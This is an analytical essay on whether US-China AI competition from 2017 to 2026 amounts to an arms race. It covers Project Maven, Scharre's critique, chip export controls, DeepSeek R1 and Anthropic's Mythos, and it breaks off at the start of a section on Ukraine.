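On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence who had largely created the Third Offset, signed the memo that founded Project Maven, a team set up to get machine learning into military use quickly. Maven later grew into a system that helped American forces strike targets in the 2026 war with Iran. In the memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work wrote that the military needed AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The only enemy he named was the Islamic State (ISIS), because the team's first task was to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against it.

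American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge of the Project Maven team, hoped software would let one analyst do the work of two or three. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he wanted it to recognise 38 classes of object, especially for the fight against ISIS. The United States would have had a use for such software whatever China and Russia were doing. In OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), Shanahan, who directed Maven, said another Pentagon office was already working on machine learning for overhead imagery when his team joined it.

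China's national AI plan also can't have been the trigger, since it came out almost three months after Work's memo. Still, Work had rivals in mind more generally. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) linked his interest in AI to the Third Offset, which aimed to win back technological supremacy over Russia and China. He wanted the team's first report five days after he signed the memo. Rivalry may explain some of that haste, but the ongoing war would also explain it.

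Cukor told a technology conference that year, "We are in an AI arms race." He said the race was happening in industry, among the big five internet companies, and he described a gap between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Commercial firms had invested $36 billion the year before, he said, and the state of their computer vision was "stunning".

### A new strategy, with AI on the list

In January 2018 the Pentagon made long-term competition with China and Russia its main priority, ahead of terrorism. It explicitly cited this competition as the reason to increase spending on defence as a whole.

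They had much less to say about AI. The complaints against China in the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) concern economic coercion, outposts in the South China Sea and general military modernisation. Those against Russia concern its neighbours, NATO, subversion and nuclear weapons. AI appears in a list of eight technologies, alongside hypersonics and biotechnology, and in a short paragraph promising broad investment and "rapid application of commercial breakthroughs".

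The Pentagon had other reasons to modernise. Its backlog of repairs and purchases had been growing for about fifteen years. Companies were also developing much of the new technology, so other states and even terrorists could get it. That would reduce the American lead even if no rival government had a military AI programme.

Kania read China's 2019 defence white paper, which warned of "technology surprise", as a response to this strategy. If she is right, an American strategy that contained little about AI helped to increase Chinese fears about technology, including AI, and the two countries are not reacting only to each other's AI programmes.

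### Helicopters first

Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to coordinate the Pentagon's AI projects and get them into use faster. The goal he gave it, as quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), was to expand the military's "advantages", without naming any rivals. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), citing outside experts, called such coordination crucial to "the emerging AI arms race with Russia and China". A board of advisers from companies, universities and nonprofits had already recommended such a centre in October 2016, nine months before China published its plan, according to GovAI's *JAIC*.

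In February 2019, the Department of Defense wrote in the public summary of its AI strategy that other countries, "particularly China and Russia", were investing heavily in military AI and threatening to erode American advantages. Arms Control Today saw this belief as the basis of the strategy. President Trump's executive order on AI, issued the day before the summary, did not mention China.

Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) highlighted a stark Pentagon warning that, without AI, the country would have "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", weaker alliances and less access to markets. But the Pentagon had used nearly the same words a year earlier, in the National Defense Strategy, about failing to meet its defence objectives in general. The warning is therefore poor evidence of new alarm about Chinese AI.

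The centre's first projects are better evidence. Jack Shanahan, who had moved from Maven to run it (and is a different man from Patrick), described them to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. Shanahan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, listed four:

- Maven's analysis of video and other surveillance data;
- predicting when H-60 helicopters would need maintenance;
- helping rescuers respond to wildfires and hurricanes;
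- finding intruders in the Pentagon's computer networks.

He repeated the warning about China and Russia almost word for word. But he had chosen the helicopters because there was enough data to train on, the return would be easy to measure, and the secretary of defence wanted more equipment ready for use. Only the work on intruders was obviously connected to rival states. A project aimed more directly at "peer and near-peer competitors" was still at an "early problem-framing stage" more than eight months after the centre was founded.

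New organisations often start with easy jobs, and Shanahan said he wanted early wins. He may have been sincere about China. Even so, the Pentagon had reacted to China much more in its language than in its projects.

### An answer to China's plan

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence legislation for fiscal year 2019. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, and its vice chair was Robert Work. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the final report in 2021, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade, the goal of its 2017 plan.

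This is the clearest sign in these years of feedback between the two countries. American reports of 2016 had helped to shape the Chinese plan, and an American commission now cited the plan's goal as a reason for the United States to speed up. Russia hardly figures by comparison. Schmidt and Work never mention it in their letter, although NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* names both countries and warns that they hope to "offset our military advantage" with AI. The Pentagon had earlier used the word "offset" for its own strategy.

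The commission had many other complaints. Its business leaders were frustrated with how slowly government moved, and it considered the shortage of skilled people the greatest single obstacle to using AI for national security. It also worried that most of the world's advanced chips came from one plant, across 110 miles of water from China. This worry involved China, but it was about a vulnerable supply line rather than Chinese AI.

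The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to raise its spending on AI research from about $1.5 billion a year to at least $8 billion. A recommendation is weaker evidence than a budget. The commission's warning may also deserve some suspicion, even if it was right, because its two leaders had their own reasons to recommend more spending. Work had been pressing for military AI since the Third Offset, before China had a national plan for the United States to react to. Schmidt came from an industry that stood to receive some of the money.

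### Scharre's case against "arms race"

Paul Scharre thought that talk of an AI arms race was greatly exaggerated. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) starts from the point that AI is not a weapon. He compares it with electricity, the combustion engine and computer networks, citing a 2018 article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had already made the comparison with electricity. Armies use electricity for almost everything, but nobody would call the electrification of the world an arms race.

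The comparison also gives some reason for concern. Scharre notes that in 1790 Europe, China and India each had between a quarter and a third of the world's manufacturing. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans controlled over 80% of the world's land. He writes that countries may well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, and that in the long run this could matter more than any military use. Williams (2025) likewise expects AI to become as ordinary as electricity but still thinks "global dominance" is at stake.

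Scharre then turns to a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races. Wallace reserved the term for states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. He put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%.

Scharre contrasts this with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. That was about 0.7% of its budget of over $700 billion, which he considers far too little for an arms race.

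The conclusion is reasonable, but the argument has a gap. Wallace's test concerns growth in military budgets, while Scharre gives only AI's share of the budget, with no growth rate for AI spending and no figure for China. AI still fails the test, because raising a $700 billion budget by 10% in a year takes $70 billion, fourteen times the Bloomberg estimate of AI spending. Doubling AI spending would have raised the total by only 0.7%. By the same arithmetic, no cheap technology could cause an arms race in Wallace's sense, however hard two countries competed to develop it.

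### The danger Scharre saw instead

Scharre thought the great powers were in a security dilemma, which could hurt them all even if none of them spent heavily. One of his examples is poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped push Germany towards chemical weapons, which increased suffering on both sides without giving either a great military advantage.

He worried that AI would speed up war. In 2016 Work had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors went to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate more to keep up, until neither had much control over the fighting. Something similar happens in financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but states at war have no regulator to halt the fighting.

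He also feared that armed forces would put AI systems into service before testing them properly. He cites the precedent of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

The Osprey shows how easily a military can skip tests, but its programme manager blamed an internal funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. If Pentagon offices cut corners to meet their own deadlines, ending the rivalry with China would remove only part of the danger.

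Scharre mainly recommends better testing and efforts to persuade other countries to test as well. This could backfire. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

Others doubt that "security dilemma" fits any better than "arms race". In *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, Brown searched American and Chinese speeches, policies and think-tank reports for signs of a security dilemma, including a clear cycle of action and reaction. He concluded that the competition was not yet a security dilemma, but might become one if AI came to favour attack over defence.

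### Three replies

One simple reply to Scharre is that countries can race to build particular weapons with a general-purpose technology. Steam power served the whole economy, but it also drove the battleships of the Anglo-German naval race, which Scharre himself calls a classic arms race. Two countries could likewise race to build autonomous drones while most AI was used in offices and hospitals. Scharre may not disagree, since Hatz lists a 2022 work that Scharre co-wrote among those that accept the possibility of an arms race in military uses of AI. To find such a race, one would have to count a particular weapon on both sides, because total AI spending would not show it.

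Another reply is that budgets hide much of the spending, because they usually list AI inside a new aircraft or missile under the aircraft or missile. The commission's estimate of $1.5 billion a year covered only "core" AI and was less than a third of the figure Scharre used for the same department at about the same time. The commission's staff also warned of large margins of error. These problems are a good reason to distrust any single number. But even if the true figure for 2020 was three times Scharre's, it was only about 2% of the budget, so hidden spending does not make "arms race" accurate on Wallace's definition.

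Private companies spend far more on AI than defence ministries do. Scharre argues that counting this money would make the race bigger but less of an arms race, because most of it does not go into weapons. That is true of the spending's purpose, but less so of its effects. Cukor said that what Maven needed could only be built with commercial partners, so money that companies spent on recognising holiday photographs could end up helping the military to recognise trucks.

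Private money also makes it harder to tell who is reacting to whom. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), describes military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. To other countries, an army hurrying to keep up with its own country's companies will look just like one hurrying to beat a rival.

### What the word "race" does

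Scharre asked governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race", because rivals who believed they were in one might cut back on testing. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a broader version of this argument in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that talk of a race could encourage haste and conflict, whether or not anyone was racing.

People have used the phrase for opposite purposes. AI researchers used it in a 2015 open letter to warn against autonomous weapons. In 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote of a "digital arms race with China" to urge the Pentagon to move faster. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, had also wanted more investment in AI, but he argued that there might be an arms race and "we're not yet in it". Officials can call for more money whether or not they say the United States is in a race, so the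 word may matter less than its critics suppose.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians benefit from the race by using it to justify what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI lobbied the American government by warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the target year in China's 2017 plan. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without the ban, but it never became law.

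Abiri cites a 2025 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, to support his view that the story survives because it suits powerful interests. He also thinks that giving up lasting protection for a lead in AI is a mistake even on its own terms, because the lead would be very short. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, he writes, shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Someone who believes in the race could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, that there is no time to lose.

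There is strong evidence that companies benefit from race talk, but much weaker evidence that the talk speeds up AI development, because the same companies would compete for customers without it. Although the talk is convenient for companies, it has some basis in fact, since China did set a target of leading the world in AI by 2030.

### Chinese scholars on the race

Chinese scholars also disagree about the term. Cai and Zhang accept it in *Escaping the Trap* (2024). They write that China and the United States have both significantly accelerated their development of intelligent weapons, and that China sees American progress as an attempt to contain its rise. They fear that the two countries will fall into five "mutually reinforcing traps" unless they adapt their old habits of arms competition to AI. They want competition and cooperation to coexist.

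In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University rejects the description of AI competition as a race. Xiao objects that AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders, that a race rewards speed over safety, and that it breeds mistrust. Xiao writes that policymakers who believe in the race come to see even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive, and that this "can become self-reinforcing". This is the spiral Jervis described, except that a narrative about the competition plays part of the role that weapons played in his examples.

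American companies may gain from talk of a race, but these scholars also have a national interest in disputing it. Washington uses the race to justify restricting China's access to technology, so China benefits when foreigners doubt there is one. That is no reason to dismiss Xiao's points, but readers have to take this interest into account, as they do with Schmidt's.

Cai has since described relations between the great powers as "symbiotic competition", in which rivals also depend on each other. Cai's *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (2025) offers this as an alternative to the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. Cai advises Beijing to cooperate more internationally but also to strengthen its own technological capabilities, and an American planner who read only the second recommendation would probably see that as racing.

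## 2022 to 2026: chip controls, DeepSeek and the contest over frontier models

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to widen its lead over China in AI both by speeding up its own progress and by slowing China's. To slow China, it has used export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. These controls mainly cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

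This can set off a different kind of feedback from the one in Richardson's equations, where A cannot reduce B's arms. Suppose A has 10 units of computing power and B has 6, partly bought from A's companies. A can widen its lead from 4 to 6 by adding two units or by withholding two from B. B is equally far behind either way, but if A withholds chips, B also learns that its supply depends on A's goodwill. B then has a reason to build its own chip factories, even if it never meant to match A's total. If those factories worry A enough to withhold more, the two are in a feedback loop, even though neither has built more AI models because of the other.

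B loses the chips immediately but needs years to build its own factories. A control can therefore slow a competition at first and speed it up later, and anyone who judges it early will see only the slowdown.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the restrictions by saying that China used this technology to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial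 intelligence by 2030".

That was the goal of China's 2017 plan, which NSCAI had already cited when it urged the United States to speed up. The bureau's rules are stronger evidence than NSCAI's recommendations that the Chinese plan produced an American reaction, because the rules changed what Chinese companies could buy.

The controls also had a purpose beyond the military one. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The bureau repeated the phrase when it briefed the public on the new rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task, would dominate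 permanently. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead gives Chinese officials more to fear than one aimed at weapons, because China could not satisfy it by keeping chips away from the PLA.

ChatGPT, the chatbot that made frontier models famous, came out eight weeks after the controls. They cannot have been a response to it.

### Tighter, looser, tighter

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon offered China versions that stayed within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted these chips too. It also began requiring licenses to export chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records.

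In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April it had blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but it let sales resume in July. In January 2026 officials began to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough chips.

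This loosening does not fit a simple spiral theory well. It came in the year after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington, when the theory would predict tighter controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If so, selling chips to a rival can be a way of competing with it.

Washington then turned to data centres outside China. In guidance of 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is. That requirement dated from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese company could still rent time on someone else's chips in a country such as Malaysia.

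The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 similar chips to train the model on which it built R1. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

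The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing controls. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) It mentions no Chinese weapon or model. Much of the history of the controls follows this pattern, in which Washington sets a limit, companies find a way round it and Washington extends the limit. This is a real loop, and it is easier to document than most because each move counters a particular earlier one. But it concerns access to chips, and is little evidence of whether the American or Chinese government builds AI faster because of the other.

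### Chips China wanted anyway

China tried to build its own chip industry long before 2022. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, traces the effort to the founding of China's two largest contract chipmakers, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. In 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030.

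Chan, of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that two waves of American controls then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". In the first wave, the first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's largest technology company. It also kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. The second wave was the rules of 2022 and 2023.

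Fundraising by the state's main chip investment fund provides a rough check on Chan's account. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2014 round came before either wave, so China clearly had its own reasons to invest. The 2019 round followed the American blacklisting of Huawei and was 47% larger, and the 2024 round was 69% larger again. These increases fit Chan's account, but chip factories also became more expensive over the period, and the sums would probably have risen somewhat without any controls. Chan also reports that China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

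Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Chan, whereas before 2023 Nvidia alone had at least 90%. Part of this shift reflects a fall in foreign sales. If Chinese companies had started with 10% and their sales had not grown, an 84% fall in foreign sales would still have raised their share to 41%. Production plans are better evidence of acceleration. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Single Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's, so Huawei links many together, which uses more electricity.

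In the second half of 2025 the United States was again willing to sell H20 chips to China, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. By then Beijing wanted independence from American suppliers more than it wanted their chips. It kept pursuing that independence after Washington relented, much as the United States continued its missile build-up in the 1960s after the missile gap had turned out to be imaginary.

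Chan concludes that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Panellists at an event described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* took much the same view. This view is plausible but is a judgment, because nobody can observe the chip industry China would have had without the controls.

### Doing more with fewer chips

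Chinese companies also responded by using less computing power. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes developers who faced "hard constraints on compute" and began to optimise aggressively. One method is a mixture of experts, in which the model consists of many specialised parts and each piece of text passes through only a few. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 is built, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, at a time. Another method is to store each parameter with less precision. The Chinese company Moonshot built a version of its Kimi model around 4-bit numbers, which take a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

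Neither method began as an answer to the controls. Researchers at Google published an influential version of the mixture of experts in 2017, and American companies use both methods too. Scarcity explains why Chinese companies pushed them so far, but the controls are only one cause of the scarcity. Chan also mentions that Chinese companies have much less capital than their American competitors, which would have forced most of them to economise anyway. DeepSeek was an exception, at least according to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who ran a successful hedge fund. He said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. (Some Chinese companies have also trained on the outputs of American models, though Chan doubts that this explains most of their progress.)

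Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their best models. This may suit a company that lacks the chips to serve millions of foreign customers, because the customers run the model on their own machines. It is also a normal way for a latecomer to win users. Meta released its Llama models to researchers in February 2023, before most Chinese companies had anything comparable. Chinese models have since overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

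### ChatGPT, November 2022

People who describe AI as a self-reinforcing race usually point to famous breakthroughs. If they are right, the rival country should have made new decisions soon after each breakthrough, and its officials should have mentioned the breakthrough when making them.

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven weeks later, Beijing's city government promised to support leading companies in building large models to rival ChatGPT. This is unusually direct public evidence of a reaction, because the officials named the product they wanted to match. In March 2023 the search company Baidu unveiled its own chatbot. On 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" but did not mention ChatGPT.

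The national government also slowed AI companies down. In July 2023 it issued rules for generative AI that made companies responsible for what their chatbots wrote and required many chatbots to pass a security assessment before public release. The rules suggest that catching up was not the government's only aim.

China was already building large models before ChatGPT. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. ChatGPT gave Chinese companies a product to copy and probably made large models a higher priority for the government. The larger national programme, AI Plus, came only in March 2024. Cowhig (2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government and daily life, with no single budget.

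### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI as its first recommendation. It asked Congress to let the government sign long contracts with AI and data centre companies, and asked for the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority for supplies. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, largely from fear of a German bomb programme that turned out to be small.

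There was a similar doubt about China. Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than to pursue AGI. JPMorganChase likewise describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on wide deployment of cheaper, "good enough" ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing along different lines, including robotics. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

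*Two Loops* (2026), by researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that China uses "general AI" for systems with broad abilities and ties it to aims such as more productive manufacturing, not to rivalling the human mind. An American who translated the Politburo's April 2023 phrase as "AGI" could easily have read a race for superhuman machines into it.

Different goals do not rule out a race, though. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI. Chan attributes China's focus on cheap and practical AI partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so Chinese companies might well compete harder at the frontier if they had more of both.

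Even if both countries wanted AGI, the comparison with the bomb has problems. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AGI would be a changing set of technologies that competitors could copy, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Chan uses the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" for China's drive to make its own chips, not for AGI. If he is right about what caused that drive, it is the nearest thing to a new Manhattan Project, and American controls helped to speed it up.

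### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step. It came close to OpenAI's best model on several tests, apparently at much lower cost. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry the same day.

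Several big American decisions came within days of R1, but they are weak evidence of a reaction to it. On 21 January Trump and a group of companies announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Work on a plan of that size must have begun before R1 came out. Microsoft had already announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety, but Trump had cancelled it on the day R1 came out.

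On 23 January, before most of Washington had heard of R1, Trump also ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. They published it in July as *Winning the Race* and opened it by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. They proposed more than 90 measures, including lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies and stricter enforcement of the chip controls. Most of these served aims the administration and the industry already had before R1.

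The part on open models looks more like a response. It called for America to have leading open models, and Chan credits it with identifying that the lack of them left China a route into foreign markets. OpenAI also changed course. On 31 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models, and in August it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1 seems to have changed what kinds of model Americans released more than how much they spent.

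China's next move is harder to link to the Action Plan. The State Council published a blueprint for AI Plus in August 2025, a month after the plan, but it had launched the programme in March 2024. Chinese companies reacted more visibly to R1 than their government did to the Action Plan. In February 2025, Alibaba announced about $53 billion of investment over three years, soon after DeepSeek, a much smaller company also based in Hangzhou, became famous.

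### Claude Mythos, April 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in software on its own, to a limited group of users. The United States already restricted chip exports. In June the Trump administration also imposed emergency export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which cut off all users who were not American, according to *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026), a summary by ChinaTechNews.com.

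Chinese alarm about Mythos is well documented. OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reported that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and called for a Chinese equivalent. Zhou sells protection against cyberattacks, so he had a commercial interest in the warning. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that officials were also worried in private. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and an OpenAI model in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

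Spending decisions followed, but the link to Mythos is uncertain. In June, *China prepares 2 trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that government agencies were drafting a plan for a national network of computing hubs. The network would cost about $295 billion over five years and use 80% Chinese technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). Two months is a short time to prepare such a plan, and the 80% target suggests that the chip controls were a more likely influence.

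In September China's industry ministry set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, as TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reported. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, so the target equals about ten million H100 chips if the ministry counts 16-bit operations. It is part of the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, which the government adopted in March, before Mythos came out.

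Chen's article was mainly about controlling the risks of AI, beginning with threats to the Communist Party's rule. It called AI an arena for "strategic rivalry among major powers" but did not ask for a crash programme to match Mythos. Officials were still unwilling to slow down, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive for Washington to curb Chinese AI.

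China may have responded in kind to the American restrictions. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. If Beijing goes ahead, each country will be withholding its best models from the other.

Two weeks after the American restrictions, the Japanese company Sakana AI launched a model that it said matched Anthropic's. A Chinese company made a similar claim for its own model at about the same time. Japan is an American ally with no military reason to race the United States, but a company in any country has a commercial reason to offer a replacement when it or its customers lose access to a valuable tool.

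### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models run from about two months to more than half a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chan put the lag at "several months or more" in April. Executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned in January that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed the chip controls among other things. One analyst suspected the executives of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

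The Asia Society, at the other end of the range, estimates that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls tightened. As evidence, it cites an April 2026 ranking in which four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, but popularity reflects price as well as ability. The gap looked wider in the most dangerous skills. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Hogue-Spears wrote in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that no Chinese company had yet shipped a model in the class of Mythos, though K3 ranked near the top in coding.

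The same gap in months can also mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Suppose ability, on some scale, doubles every eight months. The leading model is then 1.7 times as able as one six months behind. If ability doubles every four months instead, it is 2.8 times as able. The gap in ability can therefore grow while the gap in months stays the same or even shrinks, so people who say China is catching up and people who say it is falling behind may both be right.

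Anthropic argues that tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It sells frontier models, so it would benefit from weaker Chinese competition. The Asia Society, by contrast, takes China's closeness to the United States as evidence that withholding chips cannot preserve a lead. The narrowing gap does not prove this, since it might have closed sooner without the controls.

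### Competitors down the road

When ChatGPT appeared, Google reacted before any government did. Its managers declared a "code red" within weeks because a chatbot that answered questions threatened its search business. Microsoft then put billions more into OpenAI, and neither company needed a foreign threat to act.

Most of the money is also private. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 financial year, while private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Chan puts the capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. China's planned computing network, which The Business Times described as Beijing's most aggressive effort so far, would cost about $59 billion a year, or 9% of the four companies' total. The companies' fear of one another could explain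 their spending even if they had no fear of China.

The companies' rivalry can still drive the rivalry between states. Chinese officials worried about Mythos regardless of whether Anthropic had built it to beat China or OpenAI. This makes the feedback harder for governments to stop, because Anthropic and OpenAI would go on trying to outdo each other even if Washington reassured Beijing about its own intentions.

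It can be hard to separate the motives even in one person. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published an essay about AI that would soon do his job as well as he could. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his reasons for carrying on. If he slacked off, Liu wrote, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". He did not mention the Chinese state or the PLA among these reasons. But he also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

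## 2022 to 2026: the war in Ukraine and Russia's place in the race

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, has led to the clearest loop of action and reaction in military AI. Engineers on each side build drones to get past the other side's defences, and they can recover the enemy's latest model and take it apart. Their motives are easier to identify than those of American AI companies, because outsiders can rarely tell whether such a company is trying to beat China or a domestic competitor. But this loop is between Russia and Ukraine, so it may reveal little about how China, Russia and the United States react to one another.

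### Cutting the pilot's link

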